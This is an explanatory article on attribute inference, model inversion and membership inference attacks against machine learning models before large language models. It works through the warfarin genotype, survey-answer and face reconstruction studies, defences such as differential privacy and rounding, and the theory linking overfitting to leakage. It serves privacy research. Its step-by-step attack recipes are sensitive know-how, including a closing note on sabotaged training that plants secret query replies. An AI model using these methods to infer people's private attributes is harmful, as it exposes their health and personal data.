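# Attribute inference attacks on machine learning models before large language models

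## What is an attribute inference attack?

An attribute inference attack uses a machine learning model to work out a private fact about a person whose other details the attacker already knows. The model is a formula or program fitted to many past records, called the training data, so that it predicts an outcome for new cases. Medical researchers often publish a model but keep its training data private, as Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, their study of models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The published model may still allow an attacker to learn part of what those records contain.

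In an invented example, a 62-year-old patient weighs 80 kg and takes 21 mg of a drug each week. How much of the drug a person needs depends partly on their genotype for one gene, which can be AA, AB or BB. Her clinic has recorded her genotype and has trained a model on her record and thousands of others to predict a weekly dose from age, weight and genotype. An attacker knows her age, weight and dose, can use the model, and wants to find out her genotype.

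Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, write such a record as a triple $(v, t, y)$, where $v$ stands for the attributes the attacker knows (age and weight), $t$ for the sensitive attribute (genotype) and $y$ for the outcome (dose). The clinic's model predicts $y$ from $v$ and $t$, while the attacker knows $v$ and $y$ and tries to infer $t$. It also helps the attacker to know how common each genotype is in the population and how large the model's errors usually are, both of which studies commonly publish. This differs from using a large language model to guess a stranger's age or home town from their writing, where the model is the tool for guessing and nobody is trying to recover a hidden field of a training record.

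### Black-box and white-box access

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An attacker with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, such as the coefficients of a regression, the branches of a decision tree, or the weights of a neural network. A company gives black-box access when it runs its model on its own servers, and white-box access, intentionally or not, when it ships the model to customers' phones.

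Models return different kinds of output. A regression model returns a number, such as a dose. A classifier returns a category, and many classifiers also return a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to that category. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, complain that researchers use "black-box" both for services that return only a category and for those that also return detailed information on how each input moved the prediction. An attacker can do far more with the second kind of service, so the term is of little use to a reader unless the author also states exactly what the service returns.

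### The general recipe

Most of the early attacks follow one procedure. The attacker fills the gap in the record with each possible sensitive value in turn, queries the model with each completed record, and checks how well the output agrees with the known outcome. The attacker then weights that agreement by how common the value is, and keeps the value with the highest product:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t_i} \; \Pr[t = t_i] \cdot f\big(y - M(v, t_i)\big)$$

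$M(v, t_i)$ is the model's prediction when the attacker plugs in the value $t_i$, and $f$ measures how plausible the prediction's error is. For a regression model, $f$ is usually a bell curve whose width equals the model's published standard error.

Suppose that the clinic's model has a standard error of 7 mg. The attacker makes three queries:

| Genotype tried | Predicted dose | Distance from 21 mg | Fit (peak of curve = 1) | Share of population | Fit × share |
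|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 35 mg | 14 mg | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| AB | 28 mg | 7 mg | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| BB | 20 mg | 1 mg | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

BB fits the dose best, but it is rare, so the attacker guesses AB. If the model were more accurate, with a standard error of 3 mg, the product for AB would drop to 0.03 while the product for BB stayed at 0.14, and the attacker would guess BB. If genotype had little *influence* on the output, meaning that it barely changed the predicted dose, all three fits would be nearly equal. The attacker would then learn almost nothing from the queries and would guess the most common genotype.

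An attacker who doesn't know the patient's weight can adapt this method by trying each possible weight with each genotype, then adding up the products for each genotype. If the model is a classifier, the attacker can replace the bell curve with the model's confidence score for the category the person is known to belong to.

Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a guess of this kind has the lowest expected error rate for an attacker who knows only the model, its error statistics and the separate frequency of each attribute. Such an attacker has to treat the attributes as independent. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call that a very strong assumption, since real attributes are often correlated. If BB were more frequent among heavier people, an attacker who knew this should use the frequency of BB among 80 kg patients instead of its overall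 frequency. The choice of frequency matters a good deal when someone decides how much of an attack's success to credit to the model.

### Related attacks, and two meanings of "model inversion"

In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) frames the problem this way. The answer can be damaging. For example, if a clinic trained its model only on patients with a certain infection, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they had the infection.

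A reconstruction attack tries to recover a whole input, such as a photograph, that the attacker knows little or nothing about beforehand. The attacker can't try every possible image, because an image has thousands of pixels and each can take many values. Instead, the attacker has to adjust a trial image step by step to raise the model's confidence in the target category.

Both attribute inference and reconstruction have been called "model inversion". Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the term in 2014 for inferring a single genotype by running a model backwards, from dose to gene. A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, applied it both to inferring survey answers and to recovering a face from a face recognition model. The two tasks have little in common beyond running a model backwards. Reconstruction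 searches for the input that maximizes the model's confidence, which tends to produce something typical of a category and may not match any one training record. In face recognition each category is a person, so the result resembles that person, but in most other models it doesn't represent any individual.

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, call the older use of the name "model inversion" confusing, but papers still use the term differently. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses it only for reconstructing representative inputs, while Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as a form of it, which they call "partial inversion". Readers therefore have to check what the attacker recovers in each paper.

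### Overfitting, imputation and differential privacy

A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data from the same population. The size of the gap is the generalization error:

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new records}}[\text{loss}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training records}}[\text{loss}]$$

"Loss" is any measure of how wrong a prediction is. A dosing model overfits badly if its predictions are typically off by 3 mg for the patients it was fitted to and by 7 mg for everyone else. Overfitting is a plausible cause of privacy leaks because the model performs differently on people in its training data than on other people.

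Imputation fills in a missing value using the known values and general statistics. Survey researchers have used it since the 1970s to repair incomplete questionnaires. It picks the value $t_i$ with the highest $\Pr[t_i \mid v]$, the probability of that value among people who share the known attributes $v$. An attribute inference attacker has the same goal but, as Jayaraman and Evans define the two, can also use a model trained on the target's record.

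Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure. The procedure adds random noise, so that the same data can yield many different models, and the guarantee limits how much any one record can shift the odds among them. A procedure $A$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set $Y$ of possible results,

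$$\Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(S') \in Y]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, swapping one patient's record for another can make a given result at most about 1.1 times as likely; at $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it is 148. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, note that there is no agreed value of $\varepsilon$ above which the guarantee stops being meaningful. The guarantee covers only the effect of a single record. If the whole dataset shows that BB patients need low doses, anyone who queries a differentially private model trained on it can still learn that.

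### Measuring success

The simplest measure of an attack's success is accuracy, the share of people for whom the attacker guesses right. Accuracy is misleading when one value is much more common than the others. Fredrikson and colleagues give the example of an attribute that has the same value in 75% of records, so an attacker who always guesses that value is right 75% of the time without learning anything about any individual.

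In an example group of 1,000 people, 750 have the common value and 250 have the rare, sensitive one. An attacker who guesses "common" for everyone is right 750 times, an accuracy of 75%. A second attacker flags 300 people as having the rare value and is right about 150 of them. This attacker's accuracy is also 75% (150 correct flags plus 600 people correctly left unflagged), but the attack has found more than half of the sensitive cases. A third attacker flags only 20 people and is right about 19. Accuracy rises only to 76.8%, but the attacker has inferred the sensitive value of those 19 people with near certainty.

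Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the sensitive value, captures the difference. It is 50% for the attacker with 300 flags and 95% for the one with 20, where random flagging would give 25%. But PPV doesn't measure how many sensitive cases the attacker missed, and the attacker with 20 flags found only 19 of 250. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, therefore recommend reporting PPV, which they call precision, together with recall, the share of sensitive cases found.

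The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well an attack ranks people. For an attribute with two values, it is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the sensitive value than to a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Always guessing the more common value also gives 0.5, because everyone gets the same score.

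### Compared with what?

None of these numbers means much alone. Suppose that someone tests an attack on the clinic's dosing model and gets the following invented results:

| Procedure | Correct genotypes |
|---|---|
| Attack on patients in the training data | 62% |
| Guessing AB, the most common genotype, for everyone | 45% |
| Imputing from age, weight and dose, without the model | 64% |
| Same attack on patients outside the training data | 58% |

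The attack beats the common-value guess by 17 points. That margin shows that the attacker's combined information helps predict genotype, but not that the model contributed to the prediction. Francis and Wagner illustrate the problem with a dataset of professions in which an attacker infers the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy by always answering "male". The attacker uses only the general fact that most construction workers are male, yet the result seems a serious breach next to a 50% baseline.

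The attack is 2 points less accurate than imputation, so someone with the same facts about the patient and good population statistics would guess better without the model. If the attack had been more accurate than imputation, the model would have given this person information they lacked. But the result depends on how good the statistics are. If imputation could use data from only 50 patients, its accuracy might fall to 52%, and the same attack would be clearly more accurate. Francis and Wagner prefer a deliberately ideal baseline, computed from all the original records except the target's, to separate facts about a population from facts about a person. Jayaraman and Evans instead vary the amount of data, arguing that real attackers often know little about the population and that the model may be their best source on it. Learning about a population from a model is called distribution inference.

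Comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it isolates the effect of being included. Yeom and colleagues built their formal measure, attribute advantage, on this gap. A model that has learned a true general pattern helps an attacker equally with everyone, so a higher success rate on training patients suggests that the model retained something specific to them. Here the gap is 4 points. With 500 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so it would take more patients to be sure of the gap. If there were no gap, this attack would have found no extra risk from taking part, but people could still be harmed, because a correct guess about someone's genotype can hurt them whether or not the clinic ever held their record. Salem and colleagues consider it debatable whether harm that doesn't depend on being in the training data should count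 as a privacy failure of the model.

An attack can be less accurate than imputation and still do better on training patients than on others. This attack is less accurate because it uses only the overall frequency of each genotype and ignores correlations that imputation exploits. It can still do better on training patients because the model may fit them more closely than it fits other people. So this attacker gained nothing by using the model, but the clinic's model still leaks information about its training patients, which a better attack might exploit.

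## How did the first attacks recover genes, survey answers and faces?

Warfarin is difficult to dose. One patient may need ten times as much as another, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how the drug works in the body and how quickly the body breaks it down. Together with age and height, they account for 54% of the variation in the dose people need. A good dosing model therefore has to rely on genotype, so an attacker may be able to use the model to infer a patient's genotype from their dose.

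### Genotypes from a dosing model

Fredrikson and colleagues used patient records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. The records are public, with names removed, but they contain the same kind of information that other research groups keep private. The team fitted a linear regression to the records of 2,644 patients and set aside those of another 853 for validation.

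The attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose, the dose at which the patient's clotting settled into the target range. The attacker knows how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be. In one version of the test, the attacker also knows the patient's age, race, height and weight, and in the other, everything in the record except genotype.

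The algorithm extends the general recipe to records with several gaps:

1. List every possible record that agrees with what the attacker knows, using all combinations of values for the unknown attributes. (Grouping ages and weights into bands keeps the list finite.)
2. Run each candidate record $x$ through the model $f$, and work out $\pi(y, f(x))$, the probability that the true dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x)$.
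3. Multiply this by the population frequency $p_i(x_i)$ of every value in the candidate record.
4. Add up the results for all candidates that share a genotype, and choose the genotype with the highest total.

For a genotype $g$, the total is

$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{x \,:\, x_t = g} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

where the sum runs over candidates that match the known attributes and have $g$ as the sensitive value $x_t$.

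In an invented example with a single gap, a patient takes 3.2 mg of warfarin a day, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 mg. Errors of that size are realistic. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of warfarin dosing models, reports an average error for linear regression of 10 to 11 mg a week, or about 1.5 mg a day.

| VKORC1 genotype | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit (peak of curve = 1) | Share × fit | Probability after the attack |
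|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.36 | 6.0 mg | 0.18 | 0.063 | 11% |
| A/G | 0.34 | 4.5 mg | 0.69 | 0.234 | 39% |
| A/A | 0.30 | 3.0 mg | 0.99 | 0.297 | 50% |

The attack raises the estimated probability of A/A from 30% to about 50%, which makes it the most likely genotype instead of the least likely. The attacker's best guess is now more likely to be right, but it will still be wrong about half the time.

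Step 3 treats the attributes as independent. Many joint distributions fit the separate frequencies that the attacker knows, and Fredrikson and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to pick the one that assumes nothing beyond the known facts. They prove that the algorithm is optimal for that distribution, which may be far from the true one.

For VKORC1 it probably is, because the A variant is much more common among people of East Asian descent than among people of African descent, and race is one of the attributes the attacker knows. Suppose the shares in the patient's own group were 10%, 20% and 70% instead. The same dose and model would then give A/A a probability of 82%. But an attacker with those statistics could have given A/A a probability of 70% before using the model, so most of the improvement would come from knowing the population better.

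The attack can also fail because of the model itself. Fredrikson and colleagues give the example of a model that only checks whether an attribute is above or below a constant. If the attribute can take many values, running such a model backwards narrows them down very little.

### How well the genotype attack worked

The three VKORC1 genotypes make up 36%, 34% and 30% of the data, according to the slides Fredrikson and colleagues presented with the paper. Always guessing the most common one is therefore right 36% of the time. The attack's accuracy reached about 58%, which is 22 percentage points higher.

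The researchers also trained a regression to predict genotype from the consortium's records, to estimate the best a linear method could do. With full background information, the attack was only about 5 points less accurate than this regression, but had a higher AUC because it did better on rare genotypes. Fredrikson and colleagues don't state whether the regression was given the patient's dose. If it wasn't, the attacker had important information that the regression lacked, and the 5-point gap makes the attack look better than it was.

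The same model that exposed the other gene gave the attacker almost no information about CYP2C9. One genotype accounts for about 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the purpose-trained regression was more accurate than guessing that genotype every time.

The 22 points don't measure the model's contribution alone, which later researchers examined by comparing such attacks with imputation. Fredrikson and colleagues also compared results for training and validation patients. The attack on VKORC1 was 3 points more accurate for training patients, and its AUC was 4 points higher. The gap is small, but it persisted on average across 100 other splits of the data (p < 0.01), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

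### Privacy against patient safety

The team then tested whether differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, would stop the attack. They used the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the error formula that the regression minimizes. At ε of 1 or less, the attack no longer did better on training patients than on validation patients, and at ε = 1 it beat the 36% baseline by only 5 percentage points. At ε of 5 or more, the gap between the two groups returned, and by ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as on the model trained without added noise.

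They also tried releasing a differentially private version of the dataset instead of a model. This leaked more about VKORC1 than the private regressions did at every ε they tested, and the attack always did better on training patients. Leakage at the same ε can thus differ considerably depending on what is released.

Because a noisier model prescribes worse doses, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial to estimate the effect on patients. They drew patients from the validation group and used a physiological model to predict how each one's clotting would respond. They tested three starting doses for each patient: a standard 10 mg a day, one from the ordinary regression, and one from a private regression. After two days, simulated clinic visits began to correct the dose, as they would in practice. The researchers then converted the clotting readings into risks of stroke,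 bleeding and death.

At ε of 5 or less, private dosing was more dangerous than giving everyone 10 mg, with up to 1.26 times the risk of death. The private regression seemed to reduce the risks of stroke and death only at ε of 20 or more, where it offered little privacy. No tested setting both stopped the attack and matched the safety of the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data and so leaks none. Clinics were not yet using such models, according to *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, an article from WID, a University of Wisconsin–Madison research institute, so this was more a warning about possible future harm than a report of present harm.

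*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), which Fredrikson and Jha helped write, showed that much of the medical problem came from the choice of mechanism. Its method limits the size of the regression's coefficients, trains the model, and then adds noise to the trained coefficients. On the same warfarin data, this method gave accurate models even at ε = 0.1, while the functional mechanism needed an ε of at least 5 to approach that accuracy. In a repeat of the medical simulation, the new models also carried much less risk for patients than those from the functional mechanism.

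But the more accurate models were easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, one version of the new method had a mean squared error of 1.82, against 22.57 for the functional mechanism. The attack's accuracy on VKORC1 was 45% on the more accurate model and 35% on the other, which is no better than always guessing the most common genotype. Training a private model on more data also made it both more accurate and easier to invert. At ε = 0.5, using 90% of the available data instead of 10% cut the squared error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's accuracy from 36% to 40%.

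This makes the protection in the 2014 test look less impressive, since the functional mechanism seems to have blocked the attack at small ε largely by producing a model that predicted poorly. It also matters that *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* measured inversion on the validation patients, whose records weren't used to train the model. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee these patients any protection, because it doesn't hide the general relationship between gene and dose.

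### Survey answers from decision trees

The 2014 algorithm works with any kind of model, but its designers had run it only on linear regressions. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart moved on to classifiers, beginning with decision trees like those customers could train and share on BigML, an online machine learning service. One tree predicted how a person likes their steak and was trained on a survey of 553 people by the news site FiveThirtyEight. The survey had also asked respondents whether they had ever cheated on a partner, and the attacker tried to infer a respondent's answer. Another tree, trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, predicted how happy people were in their marriages. The sensitive attribute was whether the person had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

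In the black-box attack, the attacker fills in the missing answer with "yes" and then with "no", and notes which category the tree predicts each time. The attack replaces the bell curve with the tree's confusion matrix, a table of how often the tree predicts each category for people in each true category. If the tree predicts "rare" for the "yes" record and the person really likes steak medium, the attacker looks up how often the tree predicts "rare" for people who like it medium. The attacker multiplies this rate by the overall frequency of "yes" to get the score for "yes", and scores "no" the same way.

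In the white-box version, the attacker can also see the tree's branches and how many training records followed each one. BigML displayed these counts because it used them to calculate confidence scores. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and if one of those questions is the sensitive one, the counts show how people answered it. Suppose a respondent's known answers leave only two possible branches, one for people who admitted cheating and one for people who didn't. If 12 training records followed the first and 3 followed the second, "yes" is the better guess.

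The results for infidelity were:

| Method | Accuracy | PPV | Share of "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 83% | none flagged | 0% |
| Black-box attack | 86% | 86% | 21% |
| White-box attack | 86% | 100% | 21% |

The attacks were hardly more accurate than a constant guess, but the white-box attack's PPV is alarming because everyone it flagged had admitted to cheating. However, only about 330 respondents had usable records, so the attack correctly flagged about a dozen people.

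The attacks found only about 1% of the people who had answered "yes" in the General Social Survey. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) traces this weakness to the attack's use of overall frequencies. About 80% of respondents had answered "no", so the attack picks "yes" only when the error rate for "yes" in the confusion matrix is more than four times the rate for "no", which seldom happens. When Mehnaz and colleagues ran the black-box attack on a neural network trained on the same survey, it predicted "yes" for six of 15,235 people and was right about one, although more than 3,000 had answered "yes". Its accuracy was still about 80%, because most people had answered "no".

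### Faces from names

The attacker in the face recognition attack starts with much less information, just a person's name and access to a model that takes a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it can recognize. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained three such models, a simple softmax regression and two neural networks with hidden layers, on a standard collection of ten photographs of each of 40 people.

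The attack searches for an image $x$ that makes this cost as small as possible:

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

$f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's confidence that $x$ shows the named person. The attacker starts from a blank image and calculates the gradient, which gives how much, and in which direction, a small change in each pixel's brightness would change the cost function. The attacker then adjusts every pixel slightly to lower the cost function, and repeats the process up to several thousand times. Calculating the gradient is routine with white-box access, but an attacker with only black-box access has to estimate it by changing pixels and querying the model again. Each image has more than 10,000 pixels, so a single step can take thousands of queries.

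To test whether people could recognize the recovered faces, the researchers showed them to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one recovered face beside photographs of five people and either picked the matching person or answered that the person wasn't among them. For the softmax model, skilled workers identified the right person with up to 95% accuracy. This figure is a best case, because the researchers classed workers as skilled based partly on their accuracy in the same task.

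Faces from the networks with hidden layers were harder to recognize. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) wrote that all earlier attempts to invert neural networks, even simple networks, had failed to produce convincing results. Their attack did much better on deep networks by using a generative model, trained on public images, to limit the search to realistic faces. They also found that standard differential privacy gave little protection against it. One likely reason is that a face recognition model is trained on many photographs of each person, while the standard guarantee covers the effect of only one record.

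These faces show a different kind of leak from the genotypes and survey answers. A guessed genotype is right or wrong for a particular record, whereas a recovered face can count as a success if a human judge recognizes the person, even though the attacker has learned nothing about what any single photograph contained.

The causes also differ. Mehnaz and colleagues point out that a model that learns the typical features of each category, without memorizing individual examples, will probably still be vulnerable to reconstruction. They cite a proof that this vulnerability increases with a model's predictive power. A face recognition system, for example, is useless unless it can distinguish a person's typical appearance. Recovering a face can still cause serious harm if the attacker had no photograph of that person, but it is poor evidence that the model has retained details of individual training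 records.

### Countermeasures, and a successor that gets around one

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart were more hopeful about defenses than the 2014 study. For decision trees, they tried a training procedure that controls how far down the tree the sensitive question appears. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020) describes it as a simple variant of CART, a standard method for growing such trees. On the steak survey, putting the infidelity question at the top gave the best predictions of steak preference and left the white-box attack only about 1 point more accurate than always guessing "no". This is encouraging, but one small survey isn't enough to show that the top is the right place in general.

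One defense for faces was to round the model's confidence scores. A black-box attacker estimates the gradient from tiny changes in confidence, and rounding hides those changes. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.1, the attack made no progress and returned a blank image. Rounding makes very little difference to an ordinary user, who mainly wants to know whose face it is.

Rounding confidence scores doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't need them, and Mehnaz and colleagues designed an attack on survey-style records that works without them. They began with a rule that does use the scores. The attacker again completes the record with "yes" and with "no". If only one version makes the model predict the person's true category, the attacker chooses that value. If both versions do, the attacker chooses the one with the higher confidence. If neither does, the attacker chooses the one with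 the lower confidence, because the model should be less confident in a wrong prediction when the attacker has filled in the true value. The rule relies on the model having been trained on the true record, which it should therefore handle better than the altered one. Because the rule doesn't use population frequencies, it finds many of the rare "yes" answers that the 2015 attack missed.

The label-only variant starts from the records where exactly one value of the sensitive attribute makes the target model predict the true outcome. The attacker labels each of these records with that value, then uses them to train a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other attributes and the outcome. The attacker uses this second model to guess the sensitive attribute for everyone else. In Mehnaz and colleagues' tests, this variant performed about as well as the rule that uses confidence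 scores. However, the attacker must know the other attributes and true outcomes of many people to train the second model.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the target model. For a decision tree trained on the General Social Survey, the method labeled 2,387 of the 15,235 training records, and about 65% of those labels were correct. For a decision tree that predicted income from census records, with marital status as the sensitive attribute, about 78% were correct. For the neural network trained on the General Social Survey, only 56% were correct, and neither of the new attacks did significantly better overall than random guessing.

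## Does overfitting explain the leak?

In the 2014 warfarin study, the attack on VKORC1 was 22 points more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, but only 3 points more accurate for training patients than for other patients. Yeom and colleagues developed a theory about the second gap, which is how much more an attacker learns about people in the training data than about everyone else. They found that overfitting can cause this gap, but only if the sensitive attribute has neither too little nor too much influence on the model's output.

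### Measuring what membership adds

The theory starts from an experiment that a tester runs with an attacker:

1. The tester draws a training set of $n$ records at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The tester tosses a coin. On heads, the tester picks a record from the training set. On tails, the tester draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record without its sensitive attribute, access to the model, the number $n$, and full statistics about the population. The tester keeps the result of the coin toss secret.
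4. The attacker names a value for the sensitive attribute, and succeeds if it is the true one.

Attribute advantage is the difference between the attacker's success rates on the two kinds of record:

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{training record}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{fresh record}]$$

An attack that is right for 62% of training patients and 58% of other people has an advantage of 0.04, the same as an attack that is right for 7% and 3%.

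Yeom and colleagues also give an alternative definition, which is closer to how earlier studies measured success. It replaces the second term with the success rate of an ideal guesser, who doesn't have the model but knows the population perfectly and always picks the most probable value:

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{alt}} = \Pr[\text{attacker correct} \mid \text{training record}] - \Pr[\text{guesser correct} \mid \text{fresh record}]$$

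Yeom and colleagues prefer the first definition because a model can perform well on its training data either by overfitting or by learning a pattern that holds for the whole population. Either one helps the attacker and so raises the alternative score. They don't count the attacker's success in the second case as a leak, because they attribute it to the pattern, which existed before anyone trained the model.

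This objection is weaker if the guesser is ideal. Someone who knows the population perfectly already knows every general pattern, and a model that has learned only those patterns can't help an attacker guess better than they do. So the choice between the definitions matters most when the guesser is realistic and has only limited statistics.

Under the first definition, an attacker can raise their attribute advantage by deliberately answering badly about people who seem not to be in the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this because such an attacker must be able to tell who was in the training data, which is also a privacy loss. A high attribute advantage therefore doesn't always show that the attacker is good at inferring attributes.

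### Overfitting needs influence

Theorem 5 of the paper gives the advantage of the 2014 attack in the simplest case, a sensitive attribute with two equally common values. Switching from one value to the other shifts the model's prediction by a fixed amount τ, which measures the attribute's influence. The model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training records and $\sigma_D$ on other records from the population. If the model overfits, $\sigma_D$ is larger than $\sigma_S$. The advantage is

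$$\text{Adv} = \frac{w(\sigma_S) - w(\sigma_D)}{2}, \qquad w(\sigma) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{8}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, and $w(\sigma)$ is the probability that an error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ is within $\tau/2$ of zero.

The formula follows from how the attacker guesses the attribute. The model's predictions for the two possible values are τ apart, and the attacker picks the value whose prediction is closer to the known outcome. This choice is wrong only if the model's error is larger than τ/2 and in the direction of the wrong prediction.

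Suppose that $\sigma_S = 0.5$, $\sigma_D = 1$ and τ = 2. An error then has to exceed 1 unit to mislead the attacker. That is two standard deviations for a training record but only one for anyone else, so the attacker is right about 97.7% of training records and 84.1% of others. The advantage is 0.136. Keeping the same two error spreads and changing only the influence gives:

| Influence τ | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Attribute advantage |
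|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 0.093 |
| 1.4 | 91.9% | 75.8% | 0.161 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.136 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.023 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The model overfits equally in every row, with errors twice as large on new records as on training records, yet the advantage vanishes at both ends. At τ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the attacker can only guess at random. At τ = 6 the attribute changes the prediction so much that the attacker almost always infers it correctly, even on new records. Overfitting alone is therefore not enough to give this attack an advantage. More overfitting does raise the maximum advantage, which approaches 0.5 as the error on training records shrinks to zero and the error on new records grows without limit. For an attribute with $m$ possible values, the limit is $1 - 1/m$.

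The attacker is right 84.1% of the time about people whose records the clinic never used, but this accuracy adds nothing to the attribute advantage. Someone without the model who knew only that the two values are equally common would be right 50% of the time, so the attacker has gained 34 points on these people. At τ = 6, the attribute advantage is close to zero even though the attacker can work out almost anyone's genotype.

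By the same reasoning, the attribute advantage of the 2014 attack is the 3-point gap between training and validation patients. Most of the attack's 22-point lead over the constant guess must come from something that holds for both groups, such as the real relationship between gene and dose.

### Turning one attack into the other

Overfitting has a more direct effect on membership inference. Yeom and colleagues define *membership advantage* as the share of training records that the attacker calls members, minus the share of new records that the attacker calls members. Against a classifier, the attacker can answer "member" whenever the model predicts the right category. This attack's membership advantage equals the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones.

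Against a regression model, the attacker can answer "member" whenever the model's error on a record is small. With the error spreads used above, the best cutoff is 0.68 units. About 83% of training records and 50% of other records have errors below that, so the membership advantage is about 0.32. Influence doesn't matter here because the attacker already has the complete record.

Yeom and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert an attribute inference attack into a membership inference attack, and vice versa. To turn an attribute attack into a membership attack, the attacker takes a complete record, hides the sensitive attribute, runs the attribute attack, and answers "member" if the guess is right. The new attack's membership advantage equals the original attack's attribute advantage. A model that leaks attributes on this measure must therefore leak membership too, so attribute inference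 is at least as hard as membership inference.

In the other direction, the attacker picks one of the $m$ possible values at random, completes the record with it, and runs a membership test. If the test classifies the record as a member, the attacker answers with that value. Otherwise the attacker gives no answer, which counts as a failure. The attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by $m$.

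This second result is weaker than it sounds. In the example, the attribute advantage is 0.32 / 2 = 0.16 at every level of influence, including τ = 0, where the model's output can't help an attacker infer the genotype. The attacker is right about 41% of training records (half of 83%) and 25% of others (half of 50%), while tossing a coin for everyone would be right 50% of the time in both groups. The attack has an advantage only because it gives no answer for many people outside the training data, so the advantage reflects information about membership rather than the attribute.

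In a more practical version, the attacker tries every value and keeps those the membership test accepts. The attacker then guesses the most common of these, or gives no answer if the test rejects them all.

### Tests on warfarin patients and film ratings

Yeom and colleagues tried these attacks on the records of 4,819 patients from the warfarin consortium. They averaged the results over 100 random splits, each with 75% of the records for training. To vary the amount of overfitting, they trained decision trees of different depths. The 2014 attack's advantage rose with overfitting for both VKORC1 and CYP2C9, but stayed below the membership advantage. Yeom and colleagues show these results only as graphs, but Zhao and others later put the highest attribute advantage at about 0.5.

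The attack that tries every value with a membership test had a larger advantage than the 2014 attack, which surprised the researchers. Its advantage may be larger partly because it can return no answer, while the 2014 attack has to guess for everyone.

Some of these trees were too inaccurate to be useful. One overfitted tree had a typical error of 0.39 on training records and 0.95 on other records, on a scale where predicting the average for every patient gives an error of 1. A clinic would be unlikely to use such a model to dose patients. The experiments support the theory that overfitting increases the advantage, but the results for heavily overfitted trees are a poor guide to the risk from a model that someone would publish.

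The second dataset came from Netflix. Yeom and colleagues trained a regression model to predict how 2,416 users had rated *Dragon Ball Z: Trunks Saga*, based on which of 17,769 other titles each user had rated. The attacks tried to infer whether a user had rated a particular title, and none worked well. One title among so many probably has little influence on the prediction, which would fit Theorem 5. But the researchers couldn't vary overfitting and influence separately in this dataset, so the result doesn't test that part of the theorem.

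### Leaks without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues also prove that a model can leak membership without overfitting, but their proof assumes that someone sabotages the training to help the attacker. The saboteur takes a training procedure that generalizes well and modifies it so that the model gives a secret reply to one or more secret queries for each training record, and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary users almost never make these queries, so the modified model generalizes nearly as well as the original. An attacker who has the key to the queries and replies can recognize almost every training record. The attacker could also infer a sensitive attribute by trying each possible value and checking which completed record triggers the secret reply.

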